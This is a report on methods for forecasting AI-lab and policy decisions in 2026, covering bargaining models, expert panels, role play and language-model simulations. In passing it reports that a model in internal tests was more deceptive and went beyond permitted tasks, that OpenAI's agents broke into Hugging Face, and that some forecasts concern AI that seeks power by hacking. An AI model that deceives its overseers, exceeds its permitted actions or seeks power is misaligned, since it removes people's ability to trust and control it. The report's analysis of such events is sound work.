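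The following example, with invented numbers, shows how such a change affects a forecast. The scale is the length of a pause, from 0 to 60 days. Before the incident, the chief executive (weight 50) and the research managers (25) want no pause, while the safety staff (15) and government officials (10) want 30 days, so the weighted median is 0 days and the weighted mean is 7.5. After the incident, only the chief executive changes position, to 14 days, which raises the median to 14 and the mean to 14.5.

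The earlier table is wrong about the chief executive's position, and anyone who knew his new position could make nearly the whole forecast without the model. The simulated bargaining cannot produce this change, because actors in the model move only in response to one another, not to outside news. The analyst has to ask the experts for new scores and run the program again, which is difficult when the company decides within hours of its announcement.

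OpenAI expects to need more pauses, according to Teknisk Ukeblad. An analyst could therefore list the actors, prepare the scale and ask experts now what each actor would argue for after an incident of a given severity.

### Training without the live internet

When OpenAI resumed training, it kept its most advanced models off the live internet and gave them simulated sites and stored copies of web pages. Outsiders had asked for something similar. InfoCom describes an anonymous OpenAI security engineer who complained on X in September that almost all his posts drew five to ten comments telling the company to just unplug its models. He replied that training needs access to many different resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments.

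Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, also had doubts. He argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, in Iowa or elsewhere, and questioned whether the safety gain would justify this for a company acting alone. An interviewer who consulted either man in September would probably have put OpenAI close to "no change", and both were better informed than most people the interviewer could reach.

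The experts' reasons were sound, but they were judging the wrong option. Stored copies let researchers stay where they were. A scale from full access to physical isolation would have needed a step for stored copies, and the experts would have had to know that the company was considering them. Anthropic, the rival lab that makes the Claude models, had begun to restrict its newest models' internet access two weeks before OpenAI's announcement, so OpenAI was not quite acting alone.

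### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The company had planned the release for October. In internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was permitted to do, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

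The likely actors were Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems; the product teams; Altman; and, less directly, customers and investors. Outsiders could see the commercial pressure, because OpenAI's annual developer conference was a day away. They also knew that Altman had earlier that month endorsed Anthropic's call for slower development. They could not see the test results, so they could not know what Jain's team was arguing for.

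This was also a yes-or-no choice, so a small scoring error can reverse the forecast. Suppose the people who favour release (100) have a combined weight of 52 and those who want to withhold the model (0) have 48. The weighted median is 100. If an expert has overrated one manager on the release side by 5 units, the correct median is 0. On the testing law, a wrong score might put the forecast off by 20 days on a 90-day scale, but here the forecast is either exactly right or wrong by the full length of the scale. The weighted mean is 52, which is not a possible outcome. KTAB would give a 52 per cent chance of release, but there is no record of similar lab decisions to check this figure against.

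There may have been no bargaining. Jain said that OpenAI has "an extremely high bar" for models it ships to users. If the company withholds every model that falls below a fixed standard, forecasting its decision means estimating how likely a model is to fail the tests. Jain also called safety and alignment a matter of trade-offs, which suggests that people can argue about whether a model has met the standard. An outsider cannot tell which description is more accurate, and each calls for a different forecasting method.

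The answer turned out not to be a clear yes or no. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra for professional use on 17 November, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). A day later, an OpenAI document described the GPT-6.1 decision as a postponement to allow more time to meet its safety criteria. The next Astra model arrived 17 to 47 days after GPT-6.1's planned launch, depending on when in October that was. It would have been better to ask the model how long it would be until the next Astra release, though few outsiders would have thought to ask this in September.

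### What insiders argue for

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 24 November, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources to report that employees of Anthropic and OpenAI fear some unreleased models are too unsafe to release. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, insiders are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some think the problems can be solved, others want training halted, and some fear that executives will put profit first.

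Two days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had publicly called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there are reliable ways to control them. Exame reported that neither company had announced a general halt to training or releases, though both had confirmed narrower measures. Anthropic, for example, had delayed a stage of pre-training, the first phase of building a model.

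An analyst working from official statements a week earlier would probably have entered each lab as one actor with one cautious position, which would have been wrong because each lab contains several camps. The Axios report is an improvement because it describes the range of views, but the analyst also needs to know how many people hold each view and how much influence they have. Employees who talk to reporters are also more likely to be worried than those who don't.

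Even with a full set of scores, actors' preferences might not fit on a single line. The obvious scale runs from releasing new models with safeguards, through keeping them inside the lab, to stopping training. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A researcher who agrees might want training to stop, accept release with safeguards as second best, and like internal use least, since it carries much of the risk with less outside scrutiny. The model would assume that she prefers internal use to release, because internal use is closer to her position on the scale. With preferences like hers, the weighted median is no longer guaranteed to beat every alternative. Splitting the dispute into two issues, whether to train and whether to release, would remove some of the problem.

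### A pledge and an offer

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The decision lay with Anthropic's executives and board. Staff and investors could press them, and rival labs also affected the choice. The pledge was public, so an expert asked in January would have put the company's position at "keep the pledge" and its resolve near 0, where 0 means it would never yield.

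The mistake was in the resolve score. A written promise is good evidence of what a company wanted at the time, but weaker evidence of what it will do once the promise becomes hard to keep. Yet in the same month Anthropic refused to give in to the US defence department in a dispute over how the military could use its models. Experts therefore have to score a lab's resolve separately for each issue, as the 2011 model's definition implies.

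In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower development, and offered to let outside evaluators work inside his company. Altman promised that OpenAI would match the offer. An outsider who knew how hard the two companies competed for customers and staff might reasonably have scored Altman as opposed to letting outsiders in, and so given the model the wrong position for him.

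If one person, here Altman, holds all the weight, the weighted mean, the weighted median and the simulation all return his position, so the forecast is only the expert's guess about what he will say. He may have felt pressure from politicians and his own staff, in which case they belong in the table. But he answered in public within days, and nobody outside could have watched rounds of bargaining and updated the scores.

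### Models of the race between labs

Amodei's offer and Altman's reply suggest that what one lab wants depends on what another does. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents an economic model of this dependence among firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), systems that match or exceed people across a wide range of mental work. The first author is Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, not Bruce.

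Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, and safety lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would hit every firm. As more firms join, each shifts resources towards speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda, a co-author, explains in UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. More resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but below the critical number of firms they can also make the outcome safer.

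The useful part for a forecaster is that, according to UChicago Harris, if one company can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In the original expected-utility model, by contrast, a lab's position changes only when another actor pressures it or when it drifts towards the median.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, is less hopeful about restraint by one lab. In his model, three labs compete for a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any of them destroys the stakes of all three. The dangerous period of rapid progress lasts 18 months if the labs race and 69 months under a common rule. If only one lab adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partway, and their response depends on how the prize is structured.

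Gan measures the incentive to race by the smallest reduction in hazard for which a lab would accept a month's delay. At the racing pace, that figure is 8.3 per cent a month. The ordinary preference for earlier profits and the fact that each lab counts only its own share of the danger explain 0.75 percentage points of it, and the contest for the prize accounts for the rest. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that his labs would put half their computing power into research, as he had assumed they do, so the result is not a finding about real labs. He calls the numbers scenario inputs, not estimates. If the dangerous period is shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest reproduces the assumed pace.

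On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits. Using the same model, Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each lab would have as much to gain from speed as before. The offer of embedded evaluators would presumably not slow it either, since observing a lab does not in itself limit its pace.

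Neither paper forecasts a decision. Their labs are unnamed and alike, and in Gan's main set-up each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use for research and never changes it. The model includes no incidents short of catastrophe, so nothing in it could make a lab stop for a week in September. An analyst can use the theory to judge which way a lab's position would move after a rival's announcement, but would then need to ask an expert about that lab.

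The theory also gives a reason not to read too much into public statements. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues show that common constraints can relieve firms of pressure to sacrifice safety, so a company may sincerely want an industry-wide rule and still race without one. Altman's endorsement of slower development is therefore decent evidence of his position on a common rule but poor evidence of when OpenAI would release its next model on its own, so the model needs a separate scale for each decision.

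### The US defence department and Anthropic

Among the organisations that use AI, a large buyer negotiating with a lab comes closest to the setting these models assume. The dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department that began in February 2026 is a clear example. Anthropic held a $200 million contract with the department and was the first leading AI company to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The department demanded "all lawful use" of Anthropic's Claude models, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

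On 27 February President Trump and Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove the company from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared its products a supply chain risk. The department then ordered the products removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in its work.

The dispute can be put on a scale from 0 (any lawful use) to 100 (both restrictions stay). Once the department's demand and Anthropic's refusal were public, both positions were clear, which is rare in the lab cases. But with two actors, the weighted median is always the position of the one with more weight. Almost any expert would have given the department more weight, so the forecast would have been 0, meaning that Anthropic gives in. Anthropic didn't, and the two sides parted without a deal, an outcome the scale doesn't include.

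The 2011 model handles the sequence better. In it, one side can make a demand, the other refuse, the first coerce and the second resist, ending in a damaging clash, as happened here. Whether an analyst would have forecast the clash depends on the values they gave each outcome. As an invented example, suppose the department values getting its terms at 100, switching to another supplier at 60, and keeping Claude with the restrictions at 40. Making a threat subtracts 10, and meeting resistance subtracts another 20. The threat is then worth 90 if Anthropic gives in, and 30 if it resists and the department switches supplier.

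The model starts with a 0.5 chance of resistance, which makes the threat worth 60 on average, compared with 40 for accepting the restrictions. The threat is worth less than accepting them only if the chance of resistance is above 0.83. An expert who knew how publicly Anthropic had committed itself might have put the chance at 0.9, and would then have wrongly forecast that the department would back off.

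The department may have underestimated the company, and it may also have cared little about a clash. If resistance lowers the department's payoff by only 5, the clash is worth 45, and making the threat is better for the department than accepting the restrictions, even when resistance is certain. The most important input is therefore how well the buyer can manage without the lab. None of the four expert scores measures this, and the 2011 model calculates the value of a clash from the odds of winning, without considering whether the buyer could use another supplier.

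An analyst could also have misjudged who was taking part. The president helped to announce the decision, but a disagreement over contract terms looks like a matter for procurement officials, and an analyst who took that view would have given him a salience close to 0 in the table.

The dispute then moved to the courts, where this kind of model is of little use. On 27 August a federal judge in California struck down one of the department's two designations, finding "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge left the department free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

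The rulings differed because the courts applied different statutes. National Law Review explains that the statute in the California case requires an "adversary" to be behind the risk, whereas the one in Washington covers "any person" who might manipulate a product. The majority in Washington wrote that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A lawyer reading the two statutes would have had a better chance of forecasting that split than an analyst scoring influence and salience, because judges do not bargain with the parties in the way the model assumes.

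If Anthropic and the department negotiate again, the model would apply again. The analyst would need a finer scale for the restrictions, with steps such as case-by-case permission for a use, and a separate estimate of the chance of no deal.

### Adoption by thousands of organisations

The model is unsuited to forecasting how many hospitals will use AI to read scans in three years. For 5,000 hospitals, experts would have to supply 15,000 scores, and each round would contain almost 25 million possible challenges. The scores would be pointless anyway, because hospitals buy software when the price falls, when a supplier makes a good offer, or when a neighbouring hospital reports that it works, not because other hospitals pressure them.

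Diffusion models describe this process. In the best-known version, which the marketing scholar Frank Bass published in 1969, the share of organisations that adopt in a year is:

new adopters = (p + q × share that has already adopted) × share that has not

Here p is the influence of advertising and outside information, and q is the influence of earlier adopters. If p is 0.02, q is 0.4 and a fifth of hospitals already use the system, another 8 per cent of all hospitals adopt it in the first year, bringing the total to 28 per cent, and about 9.5 per cent adopt it in the second. An analyst estimates p and q from past sales of similar products, so this method, unlike Bueno de Mesquita's, depends on historical data.

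Agent-based versions give each organisation its own budget, contacts and threshold (the number of others that must adopt before it does). Ten firms with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 9 will all adopt, one after another. If the firm with a threshold of 1 needs 2 instead, only the first firm ever adopts, although the average threshold has barely changed. A small error in one input can overturn the forecast here too, and the analyst usually knows much less about any single firm than an EU specialist knows about Germany.

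Forecasters can use the two kinds of model one after the other. For example, a bargaining model might forecast when a rule on medical AI takes effect, and a diffusion model could then estimate how many hospitals buy the technology before and after that date.

Some decisions inside a single organisation do involve bargaining. A bank that wants AI to assess its staff may have to settle the terms with a union, its own lawyers and a regulator, who can delay or block the plan. Rojer's work on Dutch labour negotiations is the nearest published test of the model on this kind of bargaining. The actors in such talks tend to state their positions to one another, so experts can score those positions more easily than the positions of the people who decide whether a lab releases a model.

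## Do forecasting panels, role play or language-model simulations do better?

When OpenAI paused training in September 2026, an outsider had neither the issue scale nor the scores that an expert-elicited model needs. Forecasting panels, role play and language-model simulations can work without them, but their track records are hard to compare because each method produces a different kind of answer.

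| Method | What it needs | What it produces | Published accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-elicited model | An issue scale and three or four scores per actor | A point on the scale | Mean error of 23 to 30 points out of 100 for Bueno de Mesquita's two models on 162 EU issues |
| Forecasting panel | A precisely worded question and a group of forecasters | A probability | Few AI policy forecasts have come due |
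| Role play | A description of the dispute, a role for each player and a list of possible decisions | The share of groups that reach each decision | 62 per cent correct on eight disputes |
| Strategy game | Rules and a cast of states and companies | Recurring storylines | None |
| Language-model agents | A written profile of each actor | A simulated discussion and its result | Not measured in the experiments described below |

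### A panel on American AI policy

In May 2023 the forecasting platform Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, published the results of a two-day workshop (Aldred, 2023, *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop*). About 20 experts and professional forecasters took part, and an average of five or six answered each question. They thought meaningful US policy action on AI before 2027 was unlikely, but less unlikely if an AI incident happened first.

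That headline cannot be scored, because the workshop defined "meaningful" as reducing existential risk by a non-trivial amount, and people who disagree about the risk will disagree about whether any given law reduced it. The narrower forecasts are easier to check. The table scores four of them by the squared difference between the probability and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). A perfect forecast scores 0, and always forecasting 50 per cent scores 0.25.

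| Event | Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both main candidates discuss AI meaningfully in a 2024 presidential debate | 40% | No; Kamala Harris mentioned it in passing | 0.16 |
| Open-source developers match GPT-4 by 2027 | 45% | Yes; freely downloadable models matched it on common tests in 2024 | 0.30 |
| The US requires reports of large training runs by 2026 | 15% | Yes, by an order that Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump revoked in January 2025 | 0.72 |
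| The US limits computing power for training by 2025, with no moderate AI catastrophe first | 10% | No | 0.01 |

The average is 0.30, slightly worse than always forecasting 50 per cent. But if an order that lasted 15 months does not count as a requirement, the third score falls to 0.02 and the average to 0.12, which is good. Four questions are too few to judge a panel on, and the result here depends on how one of them is interpreted.

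The panel gave a 50 per cent chance that three of the largest labs would issue a joint statement before 2027 committing to constrain the development or deployment of AI. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. The forecast's Brier score is 0.25 whether or not that promise counts as such a statement.

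Some of the workshop's most useful forecasts were conditional. The panel put the chance of limits on training compute by 2025 at 30 per cent if a moderate AI catastrophe came first, against 10 per cent otherwise. It defined such a catastrophe as a disaster that led a senior official of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern in public. A conditional forecast can be scored only if its condition comes true, and even then one case would be weak evidence about whether a disaster triples the odds. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House that sets no limit on compute. The break-in came too late to test the 2025 forecast, but it gives some reason to doubt that a shock reliably produces binding rules.

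### Would the US government build it?

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked a smaller group a single question. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, describes the workshop. Six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy met online for three hours and followed the IDEA protocol. Assuming that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States had built the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold, they estimated the probability that a government-led project had built it. A project counted as government-led only if the government decided when to start and stop development and acquired the finished model.

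The average answer was 34 per cent, with the forecasters at 28 and the policy experts at 40. The participants also split the total among five routes:

- the government coordinates several labs (14 per cent)
- it hires one company (9)
- a government lab does the work (4)
- the government nationalises a company partway through (4)
- it compels a company by law (3)

Each participant also gave a range that they were 90 per cent sure would contain a perfectly informed forecaster's answer. The average range was 11 to 61 per cent.

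During the session the organisers showed the group how often the government had led comparable projects, based on 35 past American innovations. The government had led 23 per cent of earlier AI systems, 40 per cent of general-purpose technologies and 78 per cent of very expensive projects. Weighting all five of the organisers' categories equally gave 59 per cent. Eight of the eleven participants raised their estimates because of these data, but the group's final estimate was still far below 59 per cent.

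Anderson-Samways and Delaney conclude that the workshop barely changed anyone's mind, partly because the first and last estimates were strongly correlated (an R² of 0.9). The correlation alone does not show this, because it would have been perfect if every participant had raised their estimate by ten points. They also report that the changes were small on average, which is better evidence.

Nobody can score the 34 per cent forecast yet, and perhaps nobody ever will, because the question lapses if no such system appears in the United States by 2035. The strict test of whether a system qualifies is an experiment in which some research teams work for ten weeks without recent AI and others work for one week with the new system. The organisers accept that nobody may run this experiment, in which case a panel of experts would decide. They also note that Metaculus at the time gave a 13 per cent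 chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a differently defined milestone. Even a clear result could not show which figure was better judged, because both are probabilities that allow for either outcome.

An expected-utility model would struggle with this question too, because the five routes do not fall along a single scale and the actors have hardly begun to argue about them. The panel could still answer because its members could draw on history and their own sense of Washington. Their written reasons may be more useful than the panel's numerical forecast. For example, four members thought the government would rather support private companies than replace them, and four thought such a system might arrive before a slow government could act.

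### Finding the question

Neither panel could help with an event that nobody had asked about. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested a way of finding the right questions. For *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), interviewers asked 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three highly accurate generalist forecasters how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, and which earlier events would change that estimate most. The researchers turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight top forecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their own estimate of the extinction risk.

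A question is informative if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. Suppose an analyst puts the chance that a lab withholds its next model at 40 per cent. The resignation of the head of safety would raise it to 90, but she gives that only a 2 per cent chance, so on average finding out whether it happens would move her forecast by about 2 points. A failed outside test would raise it to 60 and a pass would lower it to 20. If the two results are equally likely, finding out will move her forecast by 20 points, so she should ask about the test. (The study's own measure is more elaborate but also combines the likelihood of an event with its effect.)

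Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. One popular question, about limits on computing power, scored 0.13 per cent of the maximum. The best interview question due by 2030, about AI systems that cut large numbers of people off from money, voting or movement, scored 3.55 per cent.

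Another high-scoring question was whether developers would have to disable an AI after it sought power, for example by hacking. The researchers had finished by October 2023, almost three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The experts had therefore thought of something like the event that led to OpenAI's pauses, but nobody asked the forecasters what a lab would do next. An interviewer could apply the same method to that question and use the answers to choose the issue scale.

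However, the study measured how much eight people expected to change their minds, and people may not react as they expect. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this once the questions begin to resolve in 2030. They also say the method takes a lot of labour.

### Putting people in the roles

Role play has people act out a decision instead of calculating it. In Green's 2002 experiments, each participant read an assigned role before reading a description of a real dispute whose outcome they did not know. In a nurses' pay dispute, two students played the management, two played the union and one played a government mediator. They met, argued for up to an hour and picked from a list the decision closest to theirs. Green compared the results with the choices of students who had only read the material and of game theorists who had also read it.

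*Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) combined five of the original disputes with three new ones. The table shows the percentage of forecasts that matched the real decision. Chance is the success rate of picking from the list at random.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgement | Game theorists | Role players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
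| Dutch artists and state funding | 17 | 5 | 6 | 29 |
| American football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 29 | 60 |
| Selling appliances through supermarkets | 33 | 15 | 23 | 75 |
| Takeover of a telephone company | 25 | 29 | 0 | 40 |
| Investment in British steel plants | 33 | 35 | 22 | 59 |
| One employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 43 | 60 |
| Iraq, Syria and the Euphrates | 33 | 51 | 75 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 50 | 82 |
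| Average | 28 | 31 | 31 | 62 |

The role players did best in all eight disputes. When Green combined the groups' answers for each dispute, he got the right decision in seven. The exception was the artists' protest, where more groups would probably not have helped if the groups as a whole tended toward the wrong decision.

Role play apparently helped because the participants interacted. Green and Armstrong (2011), in *Role Thinking*, asked naval postgraduates and university students to forecast nine disputes by thinking through how each party would see the matter. This did not improve their accuracy, whereas groups who acted out the same disputes were right 60 per cent of the time. A single analyst imagining the ministry's view should therefore not expect the benefits of role play. Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, also tested structured analogies, in which experts list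 similar past disputes and forecast from how those ended. Their forecasts were right 45 per cent of the time.

### Were the game theorists at a disadvantage?

Several commentators on the 2002 results, including Ido Erev and Alvin Roth, suggested that game theorists might forecast some kinds of dispute better than others. Green chose the three new disputes to address this objection, drawing on the kinds of conflict that game theorists had tried to forecast. The game theorists scored 26 per cent on the five older disputes and 39 per cent on the new ones, compared with 63 per cent for role players on the new ones.

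Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing Game Theory, Role Playing, and Unaided Judgment*, argued that the design had in fact favoured game theory. He was not neutral, since he had collected much of the role-play data for the 2002 study and had long recommended the method.

Green's experiments compared role play with game theorists' quick judgement, which is a weaker benchmark than a program with expert scores. The game theorists read a few pages, spent about 40 minutes on each dispute and picked an answer. They did not run a model like Bueno de Mesquita's, so the results do not show that role play beats his models. Five economics students later rated how far each explanation suggested that its writer had applied game theory, and the average was 2.2 out of 10. Only 21 of the 558 people Green first contacted took part.

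The writers' hindsight could have helped the role players. The people who wrote most of the descriptions knew how the disputes had ended, and a writer who knows that the nurses settled may give more space to the facts that led them to settle. But students and game theorists who read the same descriptions were right less than a third of the time on average, so the descriptions alone did not make the outcomes obvious.

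Green also describes a role play done before the events it forecast. In 1999 New Zealand's government split up its state electricity generator, and executives at the rival company Contact Energy role-played how the new competitors would trade. They ignored the result because it was so far from what they expected. A manager later told Green that the role play had "already foretold the future, as we were to find out to our cost". This is one anecdote from a firm that remembered being wrong, but it shows that the method can produce a forecast its own users find implausible.

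### Role play for a lab and a ministry

In 2002 Green estimated that ten role plays of one dispute would cost about as much as 50 hours of an expert's time, including 40 to write the description. That is modest for a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the US defence department. Two students could play the department and two the company, and the decisions they choose from could include ending talks without a contract. If seven of the ten groups had broken off talks, the analyst would have had a warning that a weighted median could not give.

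Lab decisions made behind closed doors are harder to role-play. A role play of OpenAI's decision on whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to include the test results its safety team had seen, which outsiders did not have.

Such a decision may also resemble the one dispute in Green's 2002 study where game theorists did better than the role players, by 84 per cent to 76. In that dispute, a drug company's board was deciding what to do about one of its drugs, and nobody in the room represented the patients. The five other disputes involved parties who had to deal with one another. A lab's management is in much the same position as the board when it decides alone about a model the public will use, so an estimate of the company's own interests might do as well as a role play. One case is weak evidence for this, and Green left the dispute out of his 2005 comparison.

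### A game about the race for AI

Intelligence Rising is a strategy game in which players run the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Baidu as they race to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Its stated purpose is to explore plausible futures and raise awareness of catastrophic risks, and it does not assign probabilities to events in the games.

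Their evidence is the recollections of the three lead facilitators, gathered by an independent interviewer. In most games the players stole one another's models or research secrets. Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally. Governments reacted slowly, and cooperation usually came only when a state imposed it.

The facilitators found that American companies and leaders in the games often clashed over autonomous weapons and then reached an agreement over policy or resources. In February 2026 Anthropic and the defence department did clash over autonomous weapons, as the players had foreseen, but they did not reach an agreement. A game lasting a few hours may encourage agreement, because players want to see what happens next and nobody loses a real contract.

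The patterns could also come from the rules. The designers cast the players as competitors and made AI advance quickly, so frequent races are not independent evidence that real companies will race. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that even American players found it hard to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other, a difficulty that applies to any role play about politics. Green's students did not face this problem, since hardly any of them were loyal to a side in a dispute over the Euphrates.

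### Language models as actors

If language models replaced the students, a program could run thousands of role-play discussions overnight at much lower cost. The experiments in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, published in November 2026, show other effects of this change.

The researchers first ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing invented people wrote rules for swarms of AI agents. The agents agreed so readily that each discussion ended at the earliest point the program allowed. An analyst who simulated the EU's fight over machinery and medical devices in this way might well see a deal in the first session, although the real talks broke down in April 2026.

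To force disagreement, the researchers then made the agents divide a fixed budget among four priorities. They ran 5,947 discussions and measured how close the result came to what each invented person had wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets

If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on 25 for each, the differences add up to 40 and the similarity is 80.

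Agents that spoke later had more influence on the result. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those built on four other models, and agents built on Mistral Large had the least. The researchers assigned speaking order and models at random, so these effects do not come from differences in what the people wanted. The effect of speaking order also appeared in a second experiment that used only Gemini models.

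For a forecaster these are sources of error. If the ministry's agent runs on a more persuasive model than the developers' agent, the simulated law will drift towards the ministry's position for reasons unrelated to politics. Repeating each simulation with the models and speaking order shuffled, then averaging the results, would correct for this, but not for a tendency shared by all the agents. The paper cites Taubenfeld and colleagues (2024), who found that agents given opposing political views drifted back towards their model's own leanings during a debate. In the paper's own experiments, a single model also wrote every group's final text, so its tendencies affected all the results.

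The researchers started 6,000 discussions and lost 53 because a model refused to discuss biological research. That loss hardly matters for a budget exercise, but a forecaster simulating a dispute over biological weapons may find that a model refuses to play one side.

The researchers say that they do not intend their simulated people as accurate forecasts of human behaviour, so their results are not a failed test. The evidence about individuals is more encouraging. The paper reports that Gudiño and colleagues (2024) found that agents predicted a person's policy choices better than the person's political orientation did. However, predicting what one voter prefers is easier than predicting what a ministry will concede.

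Any test of accuracy must also rule out memory. If a model's training data includes news from the summer of 2026, it probably includes the fact that the EU's high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027, and the model can produce that date without simulating anyone. Green disguised the names in the disputes he used and excluded participants who recognised the real case. Disguise is a weaker safeguard with language models, which are trained on far more text than a student has read and could probably recognise a 27-country negotiation over a 16-month delay even with the names changed. It is safer to use decisions made after the model's training data ends, or to publish the forecast before the outcome.

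### Combining the methods

These methods have different weaknesses, so an analyst could use each for the part of the work it does best. For example, she might want to forecast how long the testing period in the AI law will be.

A language model could read the hundreds of replies to the government's consultation and draft the table of actors, with a supporting passage for each position. Panelists should score the actors before they see the draft. Participants in the government-project workshop stayed close to their first estimates, so panelists who start from the model's numbers may stay close to them too.

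The panel would then compare its scores with the draft and, where they differ, look up the passages. If the language model put the ministry at 60 days because of a minister's speech, and a panel member knows that the figure in the ministry's current text is 30, the correction lowers the weighted mean from 45 days to 36. A second language model could draft the table separately, and if the two drafts differ on an actor's influence, the panel has no reason to trust either.

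Role play could help estimate the probability that a rival will retaliate under pressure, which experts find hardest to score. The 2011 model starts this probability at 0.5 for every rival. If the developers defied the ministry's threat in eight of ten role plays, 0.8 would be a better starting figure, though still a rough one.

A weighted mean is a sensible default for the final calculation, because the simulated bargaining rarely improved on it in Europe. The panel would also estimate the probability that the law passes. If that is 70 per cent, the forecast is a 70 per cent chance of a testing period of around 36 days and a 30 per cent chance of none.

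It can be hard to tell which parts of a combined method improve its forecasts. The analyst should therefore save four forecasts for every decision: the mean from the language model's draft, the mean after the panel's corrections, the outcome of the simulated bargaining and the panel's own direct guess. After a few dozen decisions, she could compare them to see whether the corrections were worth the experts' time.
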